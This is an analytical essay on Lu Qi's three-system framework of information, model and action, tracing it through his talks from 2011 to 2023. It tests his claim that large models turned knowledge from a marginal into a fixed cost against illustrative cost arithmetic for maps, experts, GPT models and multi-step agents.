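# Lu Qi's framework of information, model and action systems

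## The three systems and the cost rule that links them

Lu Qi's three-system framework, which he calls a "trinity" (三位一体), divides the history of technology into eras. It treats any complex system, such as a person or a company, as three parts working together. An information system obtains information from the surroundings, a model system represents that information so that the whole can reason and plan, and an action system carries out the plan. In Lu's account, an era begins when one of these capacities no longer costs something with each use because somebody pays for it once on behalf of everyone. Information went through this change in the mid-1990s. In 2023 Lu argued that large models, neural networks trained on very large amounts of data and usable for many tasks, were changing the cost of knowledge in the same way.

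Lu is a Chinese American software executive who has spent much of his career in search. At Microsoft he led the development of Office and the search engine Bing. He told Y Combinator (2017), the American start-up accelerator, that he left Microsoft "purely for personal reasons", because a broken hip needed a second operation. In January 2017 he became chief operating officer of Baidu, the Chinese search company, and stayed until May 2018. He then took charge of Y Combinator's Chinese branch, which became the independent accelerator MiraclePlus in November 2019. He still runs it.

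Two written versions of the argument give useful details. Smart Era Software Development's *The New Paradigm of Large Models* is a condensed English summary with a few lines of Chinese. ShanghaiTech University's *通用智能相变后的宏观格局与机遇* (2026), roughly "The landscape and opportunities after the phase change in general intelligence", applies the same cost rule three years later. Neither names Lu, so their wording cannot be attributed to him.

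### Information, model and action

Smart Era Software Development defines the three systems in Chinese. The information system (信息子系统) must obtain information from the environment. The model system (模型子系统) must represent that information fully and effectively, in a form that allows reasoning, analysis and planning. The action system (行动子系统) uses that reasoning and planning to interact with the environment and achieve the purpose of the complex system. The accompanying English text puts planning under action instead. The Chinese version is more useful, because a system can often plan something it cannot carry out. A chatbot that drafts a good travel itinerary but cannot book a seat has a model system and almost no action system.

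A driver coming up to a pedestrian crossing uses all three systems. Her eyes, the mirrors and the speedometer are the information system, which picks up a shape at the kerb and a speed of 50 kilometres an hour. With her model system, she recognises the shape as an elderly man, predicts from how fast elderly people walk that he will still be in the road when she gets there, and decides to slow down. Her foot, the brake and the tyres are the action system. As the car slows, her view changes and the cycle repeats. Any of the systems can fail while the others work. In fog she doesn't see the man, and on ice she sees him and correctly decides to slow down, but the car slides.

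A supermarket chain runs the same loop and pays for each part: tills and stock counts, analysts who forecast next week's demand, and the lorries and shelf-stackers needed to act on the forecast. The framework depends on the fact that these costs can change independently. For example, scanning a barcode can become almost free while the analysts cost as much as ever.

Smart Era Software Development also sorts business opportunities under the three headings, but less precisely. It puts computing hardware, fast networks and databases under information, although a database obtains nothing from the environment. Its groupings follow the layers of the software industry more closely than the definitions.

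Roboticists have worked with a similar loop, the sense-plan-act cycle, since the 1960s. A robot reads its sensors, updates an internal map of the room, computes a sequence of movements, executes them and reads its sensors again. Smart Era Software Development describes robots and self-driving cars as combining perception, planning and actuation, which is close to naming the cycle. But it classifies those machines as action systems and does not present the cycle as the origin of the framework. The resemblance is not evidence that Lu took the idea from robotics. His purpose is also different, since sense-plan-act is a method for controlling one machine and does not involve prices.

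One old dispute about the robotics version also applies to Lu's framework. From the mid-1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built insect-like machines that linked sensors to motors almost directly, with no central model of the world, and they could still get around cluttered rooms. If Brooks was right, a system can act, within limits, without a model system in Lu's sense. The three parts would then describe systems that plan better than they describe systems in general.

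### The cost rule

Economists split the cost of supplying something into a fixed part, which the supplier pays however many units go out, and a marginal part, which each further unit adds. Write F for the fixed cost, c for the marginal cost and n for the number of users. If c is the same for every user, the average cost per user is

F/n + c

As n grows, F/n shrinks towards zero while c stays constant, so the average cost falls towards the marginal cost, c, but never below it.

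Lu's turning point comes when the cost of a capacity shifts from mainly marginal to mainly fixed. His example for information is the map. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from Lu. Suppose a publisher spends $1 million a year surveying and drawing a road map, and each copy costs $4 to print, ship and sell. An online service spends $500 million a year on imagery, survey cars, engineers and servers, and each user adds one cent to its costs. Every user needs one map a year.

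| Users per year | Paper map, cost per user | Online map, cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $5.00 | $500.01 |
| 10 million | $4.10 | $50.01 |
| 100 million | $4.01 | $5.01 |
| 1 billion | $4.00 | $0.51 |

With a million users, the online map is a far too expensive way to help people navigate. The two methods cost the same at about 125 million users. Beyond that point, the online map keeps getting cheaper, while the paper map is already at its minimum cost of $4.

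In the example, the shift "from marginal to fixed" involves two separate changes. The $4 cost almost disappears, and a new fixed cost appears that is 500 times what the publisher used to pay. ShanghaiTech University describes the shift as a move from high marginal cost to "extremely low fixed cost" (极低的固定成本). This is wrong about the total fixed cost, because only each user's share of it, F/n, becomes low. Smart Era Software Development correctly pairs the fixed cost with a large upfront investment.

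The ratio of fixed to marginal costs cannot mark an era. On one natural reading, a cost is "mainly" fixed when the fixed cost F exceeds the total marginal cost, n × c. On the figures above, that is true of the paper map as long as it sells fewer than 250,000 copies. A specialist atlas with a small print run was therefore a fixed-cost product a century ago, and a popular road map became a marginal-cost product by selling well. The online map would need 50 billion users before its total marginal cost matched its fixed cost. In the example, the change comes from the collapse of c, together with an n large enough to make the new fixed cost affordable.

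Smart Era Software Development describes marginal cost as "pay-per-use" and fixed cost as upfront investment. The user pays per use, while the supplier makes the investment. A driver in 1990 bought a map for each new city and made a trip to the shop to get it. A driver today pays nothing for one more map, because a company has already paid for all of them and recovers the money elsewhere, mostly from advertisers. Lu's rule is easiest to defend as a claim about what it costs people to obtain information. The supplier's investment and revenue explain how that cost could fall so far.

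### Information in 1995–96

Smart Era Software Development dates the information turning point to 1995–96. ShanghaiTech University dates it to 1995 and ties it to the spread of Mosaic, an early graphical web browser, and of TCP/IP, the rules computers use to exchange data on the internet. Mosaic came out in 1993, and the internet's forerunner had run on TCP/IP since 1983, so the date marks when these technologies were adopted rather than when they were invented. This fits the rule, which depends heavily on the number of users.

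One objection from information economics is that the cost of information was already mainly fixed before 1995, so it could not have moved from marginal to fixed that year. In *Information Rules* (1999), Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian made it a first principle that information is costly to produce and cheap to reproduce. This was true before the internet. A newspaper pays its reporters before it prints the first copy, and a film studio spends nearly its whole budget on the first print.

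Whether the objection succeeds depends on which cost one considers. In the 1990s, the web made information cheap to distribute. Producing it did not become cheap, because somebody still had to survey the roads for a map. The map publisher GeoSystems already had the cartography when it put its MapQuest service on the web in 1996. Copying had become cheap earlier, with the photocopier, the floppy disk and then the CD-ROM. A publisher could press a whole atlas onto a disc for very little, but still had to ship the disc to a shop, and customers had to go there to buy it.

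The web's largest effect was on distribution. Shapiro and Varian distinguish distribution from copying, pointing out that tape recorders made copies cheap but no easier to deliver, radio did the reverse, and digital networks lowered both costs at once. ShanghaiTech University also refers to the cost of obtaining and distributing information (获取与分发) and describes information as breaking free of distance and physical carriers. In the map example, most of the $4 was paper, transport and the shop's margin. Those were the marginal costs of information, while the content itself had always been a fixed cost.

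So Lu's rule still holds after this objection, but in a narrower form. Only the cost of delivering information, not the cost of the information itself, went from marginal to fixed. Household bills are one piece of evidence for his date of 1996. In December of that year America Online, then the largest American online service, replaced its hourly charges with a flat $19.95 a month, so an extra hour of looking things up no longer added to a subscriber's bill.

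Once publishing a page cost next to nothing, people published far more pages than anyone could look through, and finding the right one became the main cost of obtaining information. A search engine makes that cost fixed too. Google, founded in 1998, copies and indexes the web whether one person searches or a billion do, and each extra query adds little to the cost. Advertisers cover the fixed cost, so search is free for users.

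The formula also helps explain why such markets end up with a few very large firms. In the map figures, a service with a billion users has a fixed cost of 50 cents per user, while a rival with 100 million users would have to spend $5 per user to match its quality. The rival must charge more, offer less or lose money, all of which make it hard to catch up. ShanghaiTech University credits the shift in information costs with two decades of internet platforms but does not describe this mechanism, which is an inference from F/n + c and a fairly safe one for search.

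Applying the cost rule to the other companies in the story is much less safe. Smart Era Software Development groups the rise of Google, Apple and Amazon as past turning points. Amazon's catalogue is a fixed cost, but every parcel needs a box, a warehouse worker and a van. Apple has to build each phone it sells. Cheap information surely helped both companies, by making it easier to compare books and by giving people a reason to carry a smartphone. But that is a looser claim than the cost rule, and it would apply to almost any business that did well after 1995.

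The rule also cannot predict which company will win within search. Yahoo and AltaVista were both running by the end of 1995, more than two years before Google, and could deliver information just as cheaply. Lu saw this competition up close, having joined Yahoo as an engineer in 1998 and risen to run engineering for its search and advertising technology.

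## Lu's earlier talks on digitization and data, 2011 to 2022

Lu joined Microsoft in January 2009 to run its online services, five months before the company launched Bing. Google had most of the search market, so he had good reason to argue that search should become something else. In making that argument, he talked about capturing the world in digital form, modelling it and helping people act on it. These are the three capacities of his later framework, but he mentioned them in separate passages rather than as parts of one system. The records of these talks do not contain the rule about marginal and fixed costs.

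### Microsoft, 2011 to 2014

In March 2011 Lu spoke at Imagine 2011, an event that Microsoft's advertising team held on the company's campus. The account in Microsoft (2011) is a company blogger's paraphrase, so its wording is not Lu's. Lu complained that the web was a graph of topics, made of nouns and phrases. That had been fine ten years earlier, but since then Facebook had brought people and their relationships online, and phones had made location matter. Lu said that Microsoft, Google and Nokia were using their mapping work to build a digital copy of the planet, in which every physical place would have a detailed counterpart.

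He wanted search to move beyond the page of ten blue links, work out what the user was trying to do and help complete the task. The blogger's examples were "baby steps", among them Bing's air fare technology, which Microsoft had acquired with the start-up Farecast in 2008. Farecast collected ticket prices and predicted whether a fare would rise or fall. In Lu's later terms, it had an information system and a small model system, but action was mostly an aspiration in 2011, and the user still had to book the ticket.

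A much fuller record survives of a speech to the advertising industry, in an undated Microsoft transcript that names Qi Lu as the speaker. Lu mentions Tim Cook's apology for Apple's faulty maps, published on 28 September 2012, and a colleague on stage refers to the Windows 8 launch on 26 October as still to come, so Lu must have spoken between those dates.

He told the advertisers that the web had grown from a collection of documents into a "web of the world", made up of people, places, things and the relationships between them. Its oldest structure was topical and covered tens of trillions of documents. Facebook had added a social structure. The technology industry was now adding a geographical one by "digitizing our planet", including every road and building, and Microsoft had designed its own cameras and flown them on aircraft and satellites to do this. Apps would add another structure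 once developers connected them through the people and things those apps dealt with. Lu described search as the gateway to all of this and again said that it should let users take action as well as find information.

Of Lu's Microsoft talks, the same speech comes closest to stating the cost rule. He said that machine learning could cheaply capture any stable pattern that people can recognise. Because recording people's digital behaviour had become so cheap, he said, "we can model pretty much everything we do". Devices and cloud services would use those models to understand a person's situation and anticipate what came next, an ability he called the hallmark of human intelligence.

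Lu's 2012 claim was also about costs, but he treated cheap models as a consequence of cheap data. In the later three-system framework, models have their own cost and their own turning point, which comes more than 25 years after the one for information.

The machine learning of 2012 helps explain why the later version needs that separation. Most systems then did a single job. A team that had built a speech recogniser and now wanted to recognise road signs had to collect and label thousands of pictures and train a second system. If each job costs D in data, labour and training, then k jobs cost roughly k × D. Cheaper recording reduces D, but the total still rises with every new job. A model for one job could serve millions of users at little extra cost, so its cost was already largely fixed with respect to users, but each additional job still had a marginal cost. Lu did not make this calculation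 in the speech. It applies his later rule to an earlier period, and it suggests that cheap data alone was not enough to model "everything".

Lu also began to describe Bing as a source of information for other products rather than a website. *The Future of Search Goes Beyond the Search Box*, an undated post by Jeff Meisner on Microsoft's official blog, quoted a report by The Verge of Lu's remarks at a company event. Lu said that devices worn on the wrist or as glasses would give Bing context that a typed query lacks, and that people would express what they wanted by voice and gesture. He still headed the Online Services Division, a job he gave up in July 2013, so the remarks date from before then. In the framework's terms, they concern an information system that picks up more about the user's surroundings.

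Lu returned to the "web of the world" in *Organizing the Digital World to Empower People to Do More, Know More*, the abstract of his keynote at the World Wide Web Conference in Seoul in April 2014. He proposed to organise this digital universe with a "computational fabric" of information, services and experiences. Only information corresponds to one of the three systems in his later framework, because services and experiences are kinds of product. An email service, for example, involves all three systems, since it receives messages, sorts out the spam and sends replies.

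### Data as a means of production, 2017

By the time Y Combinator published its interview with him in November 2017, Lu had a more definite theory of what drove progress in AI. Daniel Gross, a partner at the accelerator, asked how China's approach differed from America's. Lu began by saying that a company could hire 10,000 great engineers, or even a million, and they still could not write a program that understood conversation or recognised the objects in a picture, because nobody can spell out the rules. He compared this with childhood, when parents do not write code into a child's brain and the child learns from what it sees and hears. In his account, those observations are data that contain knowledge, and engineers can write software that learns from the data.

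From this Lu concluded that data would be the primary means of production in the AI era. He said that in farming societies it was land, which is why people organised their lives around land and fought wars over it. In the industrial era it was equipment, along with financial capital and human talent. "Means of production" is a Marxist term, and Lu mentioned later in the interview that he had studied Marx as a compulsory subject and had wanted as a child to become a philosopher. He thought the theory had problems but admired the *Communist Manifesto* as a piece of writing.

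The first half of the argument was well supported by 2017. Engineers had tried for decades to write rules for speech and vision, and systems trained on examples had come to work better. The comparison with land is weaker, because two companies can train on copies of the same data while two farmers cannot plant the same field. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti later made this difference central to their work on data markets. A company can still exclude others by keeping its data secret, much as a farmer can fence a field. Speaking for Baidu, Lu said the company was using blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, to build data platforms, because people would increasingly need to know where data came from and who should be paid for it.

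More data also brings diminishing returns. In July 2017 Chen Sun and colleagues at Google trained image-recognition systems on up to 300 million pictures and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the number of pictures, so each tenfold increase in data brought about the same gain. On that pattern, a country with four times as much data as its rival gets about 60 per cent of the gain from a tenfold increase, which is a real but not decisive advantage. Some systems hardly needed to collect data. A month before the interview came out, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without using human games. However, Go has exact rules that a computer can simulate and conversation does not, so this objection does not defeat Lu's own examples.

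Lu's first argument for China was access to data. He said that China had different social and economic policies on data, and that companies could acquire and use it more easily "for certain segments, not on everything", though he did not name the segments. He also said that the Chinese government was more willing to invest in infrastructure and talent, and pointed to its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

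His most detailed example was the self-driving car. Five city governments were working with Apollo, Baidu's open platform for autonomous driving, on projects such as driving schools that would test and certify vehicles instead of people. Baidu was also helping to plan Xiong'an, a new city that the government was building almost from nothing. Lu pointed out that street lights exist because human drivers see with their eyes, and that a new city could design them for lidar, radar and cameras instead. This matches what his later framework calls the information system, and it moves part of the cost of sensing the road from each car to the city. Once the city has paid for the lights, another thousand cars can use them for almost nothing. Lu did not mention this saving, but it has the same form as his cost rule.

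He expected China to deploy self-driving vehicles in more forms and on a larger scale than other countries within three to five years. The result by late 2022 was mixed. The American company Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, almost two years before Baidu began charging for driverless rides in Wuhan and Chongqing. City governments had helped get cars onto the road in China, and Baidu had by then given more than a million robotaxi rides, most with a safety driver on board.

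Lu also thought the value of data depended on where a company collected it. American companies had trained their voice assistants to work in large American houses. Chinese homes were more like homes in Japan, India and Brazil, so a smart speaker that could pick out a voice across a Chinese living room would have a better chance of selling abroad.

Lu thought data gave China an advantage in building and selling products from methods that other people had invented, but he did not expect the country to lead in research. He considered groundbreaking work like that of DeepMind and OpenAI unlikely in China in the next few years, because researchers there too often worked for personal fame or money. He hoped China would have laboratories of that standard within five to ten years.

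Action comes up in the interview mainly in a story about a bicycle. A Microsoft colleague had persuaded Lu to learn to ride a "backwards brain bike", whose wheel turns the opposite way to the handlebars. Riders know what to do and still fall off, and Lu broke his leg in such a fall. He said Microsoft's failure in mobile phones was similar. Its managers knew that mobile mattered and worked very hard at it, but out of habit they built a PC product in a smaller form. In the framework's terms, the company's model system worked and its action system failed, though Lu used the story to illustrate a point about company culture.

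At the CES trade show in Las Vegas in January 2018, Lu listed data among China's advantages, along with population, industrial clusters and government policy, according to a report by 广胜 (Guangsheng) for the Chinese internet company NetEase. Lu said that the United States still led in the most advanced technology and talent, but that the gap was closing quickly.

### When the framework first appeared

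Lu had combined the three systems and stated the cost rule by 2023, but the date he first did either is unknown.

| Part of the framework | Earliest record among these talks | How Lu put it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | March 2011 | Mapping firms are building a digital copy of the planet |
| Model | March 2011 | Search should understand what the user intends |
| Action | March 2011 | Search should complete the user's task |
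| Low cost as a cause of change | Autumn 2012 | Cheap data makes it possible to model almost everything |
| Three systems in one scheme | Unknown, 2023 at the latest | A "trinity" |
| Shift from marginal to fixed cost | Unknown, 2023 at the latest | The turning point of an era |

If Lu presented an earlier version of the framework, he most likely did so in the talks he gave in Chinese between 2018 and 2022. He spent most of those years advising founders, which included explaining where technology was heading. Digitization remained one of his themes. In August 2018, he told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr that blockchain had long-term potential partly because it digitized trust. An English summary of a talk, *New entrepreneurial opportunities in a changed world*, presents technology as the core driver of new companies and predicts that innovation will shift from West to East. It calls the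 speaker only "Lu", probably Lu Qi, and is undated, so it doesn't show when any of his ideas began. Any talks he gave on the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds that many technology companies promoted in 2021 and 2022, could also push back the framework's earliest known date.

It is well documented that Lu talked about digital representation, learned models and action more than ten years before he used them to explain large models, but it is an inference that he built the framework out of those earlier ideas. The ideas were common in the search business. Google introduced its Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things, in May 2012 with the slogan "things, not strings", months before Lu described the web in similar terms to advertisers. Lu also had another possible source at Baidu. 广胜 reported that Apollo's head of development spoke at CES about improvements to the software's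 positioning, perception, planning and simulation, a division close to the sense-plan-act cycle of robotics. Lu gave the opening speech at the same event, so he certainly knew of this way of dividing up a machine's work, but that does not establish that he borrowed it.

The clearest change in Lu's argument between 2017 and 2023 is in what he treats as scarce. In 2017 it was data, and he said little about the cost of the software that learns from it. In the summary by Smart Era Software Development, which matches his 2023 scheme, the new factor of production is the model. The summary still lists China's huge stock of domestic data among its advantages, but the decisive milestone is now a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Data of the right kind was no longer so hard to get. OpenAI had trained GPT-3, the predecessor of that model, mostly on text from a public web archive that any laboratory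 could download. The hard part was turning the archive into a model that could answer questions. OpenAI, which did this, was one of two companies Lu had named in 2017 as doing research he did not expect to see in China for years.

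## The 2023 talks on large models and the falling cost of knowledge

Lu gave his talk on large models several times in China in the spring of 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Tencent News published the Shanghai version in April as *我的大模型世界观*, roughly "My view of the world of large models". In it, Lu described each person as a combination of three kinds of model. Cognitive models let people see, hear, think and plan. Task models let them climb stairs or peel an egg, and domain models make one person a doctor and another a lawyer or a programmer. He said everything people contribute to society comes from some mix of these.

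Smart Era Software Development leaves this idea out of its summary, but the idea makes the argument about cost easier to follow. If a doctor's knowledge is a model, a patient who pays for a consultation is renting that model, and the price could change a great deal once a machine has a copy.

### From the expert's hour to the trained model

An expert's knowledge already has a large fixed cost, her education, but few people can share that cost. Suppose it costs $500,000 to train a doctor, who then gives 50,000 hours of consultations over her career and is paid $150 an hour. (These figures are illustrative and don't come from Lu.) Her training adds $10 to the cost of each hour, bringing it to $160. If patients want another 50,000 hours, somebody has to train another doctor. The average cost stays at about $160 an hour however many patients there are, because training costs rise with demand.

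ShanghaiTech University draws a similar contrast. Looking up knowledge, summarising it and combining it across disciplines used to require long schooling and expensive human time. According to the university, large language models ended that dependence by compressing knowledge into their parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The developer pays to train the model once and can then create a second AI doctor by copying a file.

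"Compression" here means storing text in fewer bits, as in information theory. During training, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at each point in a text. Storing a token to which the model assigned probability p takes −log₂ p bits. After "The capital of France is", storing "Paris" takes about 10 bits if the model gave it a probability of one in a thousand, but only 0.15 bits if the probability was 0.9. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimize the average number of bits per token, so the parameters come to encode facts, grammar and common patterns of argument to the extent that these help with prediction.

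A large model usually reproduces facts that appear often in its training text, but it can get rare ones wrong in equally confident prose. Someone may therefore have to check each answer, and Lu's argument leaves out the cost of that checking.

Smart Era Software Development places the turning point for models in 2022–23, and ShanghaiTech University places it in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Like the 1995–96 date for information, this is when people adopted the technology. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and already contained much of the same knowledge, but it tended to continue a text rather than answer a question.

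### GPT-1 to GPT-4 as evidence

Smart Era Software Development presents OpenAI's series of models as the framework "realized in practice". The parameter counts below come from slides by Tsinghua University. OpenAI did not publish figures for the last two models.

| Model | What it added | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | One pre-trained network, adjusted for each job, could beat networks built for a single job | 110 million |
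| GPT-2 (2019) | The network could attempt some jobs without any adjustment | 1.5 billion |
| GPT-3 (2020) | It could pick up a new job from a few examples in the user's request | 175 billion |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | Training on instructions and human feedback made it reliable in conversation | Not published |
| GPT-4 (2023) | It accepted images as well as text, and could use outside software through plug-ins | Not published |

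The entry for GPT-2 differs from Smart Era Software Development, which credits that model with introducing fine-tuning, the further training of a trained network for a particular task. GPT-1 already relied on fine-tuning, and OpenAI's GPT-2 paper was notable for trying to do without it.

The series supports Lu's argument mainly through the cost of new jobs. Before large models, k jobs cost roughly k × D, where D was the data, labour and training for one job. With GPT-3, the developer pays P once for the general model, and each job then costs a much smaller amount, e, for somebody to write and test a request. The total becomes

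P + k × e

More than 300 applications had been built on GPT-3, according to the slides from Tsinghua University. Suppose a separate system costs $100,000 (D), the general model costs $10 million (P) and each request to it costs $1,000 (e). At these invented costs, 300 separate systems would cost $30 million, while the general model and 300 requests would cost $10.3 million. The gap widens with every further job. This shift from marginal to fixed cost is the strongest part of Lu's case, because one model now covers work for which a company once needed many.

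Lu's rule concerns both the cost of setting up a new task and the cost of each use. From GPT-1 to GPT-3, setup became cheaper but each use became more expensive. A network like GPT-3 uses all its parameters for every token, at roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so GPT-3 needed about 1,600 times as much computing per token as GPT-1.

### Jobs, information companies and founders

Smart Era Software Development relies on published forecasts about jobs and muddles them. It says that, according to OpenAI, 19 per cent of the global workforce will see at least half of their tasks affected. It then cites Goldman Sachs for 300 million jobs that AI could automate, and adds in the same sentence that 80 per cent of American workers will see an effect of at least 10 per cent. The 19 and 80 per cent figures both come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, most of them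 at OpenAI, and describe American workers only. That paper counts a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality.

Exposure does not necessarily lead to unemployment. If a model halves the time for half of a worker's tasks, and all her tasks take equally long, she saves a quarter of her day. Her employer can cut a quarter of the staff, or keep them all and get a third more work done. The choice depends on how much more of the work customers would buy at a lower price, which the exposure figures do not measure.

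In Shanghai, Lu warned that a large model would gradually learn whatever models a person had, and that only original insight would keep its value. Smart Era Software Development gives similar advice, with less emphasis on technical skill and more on insight, perseverance and using AI as a "copilot". Neither addresses how many people could earn a living from insight. If a firm used to employ twenty people to carry out one person's idea, the advice helps only the person with the idea.

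Lu also told the Shanghai audience that most digital companies, including Google, Microsoft, Alibaba and ByteDance, essentially move information around. That business is at risk if people can get the knowledge directly. Someone who searches for how to contest a parking fine gets links and reads three pages with advertisements, whereas a model can draft the letter. Smart Era Software Development predicts that search will become a conversation that completes tasks, and says search companies will need sources of revenue beyond advertising.

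They also face a higher cost per query. In February 2023 John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. But a company that moves information can also build models, and it can spread the fixed cost over its existing users. Google did this with its Gemini models. Lu's classification identifies which businesses have to change, but it gives little reason to expect newcomers to replace them.

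Smart Era Software Development recommends that founders sell "golden shovels" at the information layer, meaning the storage, fast connections and other equipment that every model developer needs. At the model layer, it points to open models such as Meta's LLaMA and to cheap ways of specialising them. One of these, low-rank adaptation, shows how small e can be. A layer of a network may hold a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or almost 17 million. A founder can leave that table unchanged, train two smaller ones of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and add their product to it. This means training about 65,000 numbers, or 0.4 per cent of the original total. At the action layer, the paper recommends robots, self-driving vehicles and spatial computing.

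The summary also warns of a "Matthew effect", in which organisations with the most computing power, data and capital pull further ahead, and advises small companies to look for niches and data of their own. Yet it cites OpenAI as a small team that beat larger incumbents. These two points are easier to reconcile given that the small team needed a large company's money to pay P. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and promised billions more in January 2023.

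### Carlota Perez's phases

Smart Era Software Development borrows from the economist Carlota Perez to forecast what comes next. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she described five revolutions, starting with mechanised cotton spinning in 1771 and ending with the microprocessor in 1971. Each begins with an "irruption" of new technology and passes into a "frenzy", when investors put money into it faster than it can earn any. A crash follows, then "synergy", when the technology spreads through the whole economy, and finally "maturity", when its markets fill up. Applied to AI, this gives an early bubble and then a period dominated by new firms built on fixed-cost models.

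Lu's account fits Perez's theory that each revolution has a key input, such as steel or oil, whose falling price changes what businesses find worth doing. Knowledge from large models could be such an input. But Perez's "turning point" is the crash and the reform of institutions that follows it, roughly halfway through a revolution, while Lu's comes at the start of an era. Treating the terms as equivalent would imply that the bubble was over in 2023.

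The dates also fit poorly, since Perez's revolutions last about half a century and Lu's turning points for information and models are 27 years apart. His date of 1995–96 falls in the frenzy phase of her fifth revolution. Perez described AI in a 2024 article, *What Is AI's Place in History?*, as a development within the revolution that the microprocessor began. On her reading, there is no new sequence of four phases to apply. An AI bubble is still possible, since investors can overpay for any technology, but her theory does not predict one in the way the summary suggests.

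### The cost of each answer

The most direct objection to Lu's central claim is that a large model has to run again for every user. The developer pays for training once, but running the trained model, known as inference, uses computing power each time. *大模型及其发展趋势* ("Large models and their development trends"), an undated text from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, describes commercial use as expensive and says that more use can even mean larger losses. It attributes this to networks that activate all their parameters for every token, and contrasts them with the human brain, which runs on 20 watts.

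The comparison with the brain is little help in judging cost, because people don't hire experts such as lawyers for their low energy use. The point about activation is more useful, and developers have acted on it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token. It needs about a fifth of GPT-3's computing per token.

Smart Era Software Development inadvertently supports the objection. It defines a marginal cost as "pay-per-use" and reports that OpenAI charges developers by the token. By that definition, the software companies that built products on GPT-4 in 2023 paid a marginal cost for knowledge.

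This cost depends on the task. *AI Models Are the New Rebar* (Dubach, 2026) gives a price of $3 per million input tokens for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic's list price for output was $15 per million. At these prices, a 500-token question with a 500-token answer costs 0.9 cents. A user who asks ten such questions a day adds about $33 a year, compared with one cent a year for a user in the earlier map example.

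An agent, a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, costs far more, because it has to read the record of its earlier steps before each new one. Suppose it starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents. Each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, of which the model writes 500 and its software tools return the rest. Over k steps the model reads

10,000k + 2,000 × k(k − 1)/2

tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps.

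| Task | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 850,000 | 12,500 | $2.74 |
| 50 steps | 2,950,000 | 25,000 | $9.23 |
| 50 steps, with stored text at a discount | 2,950,000 | 25,000 | $1.63 |

Doubling the number of steps more than triples the cost. The last row assumes that the developer stores the record between steps. Anthropic charged a quarter more than the input price to store the record and a tenth of the input price each time it was reread. The discount on rereading removes most of the bill, but the remainder covers only one task by one user.

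These are prices, and the supplier's own cost could be lower or higher. More use increases a supplier's losses only when the price of a further answer is below its marginal cost. That is always true of free users who bring in no advertising, and it can be true of customers on flat subscriptions. At the discounted rate in the table, a customer who pays $20 a month has used up the fee after 12 tasks. America Online could offer a flat fee because an extra hour cost it little, but the same offer is riskier for a company selling agents.

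Even the cost of the computers is only partly fixed. When demand exceeds a company's own capacity, the company must rent more computers at the market price, so the cost rises with use. Long contracts fix the cost for a time, but only up to the number of answers those computers can produce. A map service needs far less new equipment to add a million users.

### Falling prices and the expert's hour

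The price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. According to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, the price of the cheapest model that matched GPT-3.5 on a broad test of knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a drop of more than 99 per cent. Dubach reports that by March 2026 Alibaba's Qwen 3.5-35B matched Claude Sonnet 4.5 on selected benchmarks and cost 10 cents per million input tokens, while Claude cost $3. At Qwen's price, the input for the 50-step task costs 30 cents instead of $8.85. This match may not hold for every kind of work, but Qwen would still be much cheaper if it needed three times as many tokens.

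Total spending does not have to fall when prices do. Pichai (2025), Google's chief executive, told the company's annual developer conference that model prices had dropped significantly. He said Google now processed more than 480 trillion tokens a month across its products and developer services, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. The price per token would have had to fall by 98 per cent over that year to keep the total bill constant. When prices drop, people use models more, and they also move to stronger models and longer tasks. For Lu's argument, this means that c can stay high for the newest abilities even as it approaches zero for older ones.

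Lu's defenders have a better reply than falling prices. His comparison is between a model and an expert, and an expert's hour costs far more than an agent's. Take a task that occupies a lawyer for an hour, at $300. Even without the discount for stored text, the 50-step agent costs $9.23, or 3 per cent of her fee. An error rate changes the calculation, because the lawyer has to check the work. If each attempt costs c to run and v to check, and succeeds with probability q independently of earlier attempts, the expected cost of one acceptable result is

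(c + v)/q

Suppose half of the attempts succeed. If checking takes 15 minutes, v is $75 and the result costs $168, well below $300. If it takes 45 minutes, v is $225 and the result costs $468, so she should do the work herself. Free computing would save only $18 in either case. For expert work, whether a model is worth using often depends on the marginal cost of the human check, which cheaper tokens don't reduce.

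This reply works for legal research or medical advice, where the alternative is a professional, but is weaker for a question that a search engine could answer almost for free. It also changes Lu's claim that knowledge went from a marginal to a fixed cost in 2022–23. Both costs remain, but for many tasks the marginal cost fell from hundreds of dollars to a few dollars or cents, and a fall that large can reorganise an industry even if the cost doesn't reach zero.

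The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb reached a related conclusion before ChatGPT existed. In *Prediction Machines* (2018) they described AI as a fall in the price of prediction, which they define as using available information to fill in missing information. When something becomes cheap, people use more of it, and its complements gain value. One complement of prediction is judgement, the ability to decide how much each possible outcome matters. A model may estimate that a lump has a 4 per cent chance of being cancerous, but a doctor's decision to operate also depends on how bad a missed tumour would be compared with needless surgery.

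Their account separates prediction from judgement, which Lu combines by putting both reasoning and planning under "model". Recognising the lump is prediction, while choosing the operation also takes judgement. This separation explains why the lawyer's time can remain valuable after drafting becomes cheap. Lu's "insight" resembles judgement, but he expects large models to keep learning what people know, which would leave less and less that only people know.

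Judgement can also become a fixed cost. Once a hospital has decided to operate on patients whose risk is above 3 per cent, software can apply the rule to every patient. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argued in *Power and Prediction* (2022) that AI separates prediction from judgement, which lets an organisation move the judgement to different people. The few people who set the threshold then gain influence over cases they never see, and the doctors who used to judge each case lose some influence.

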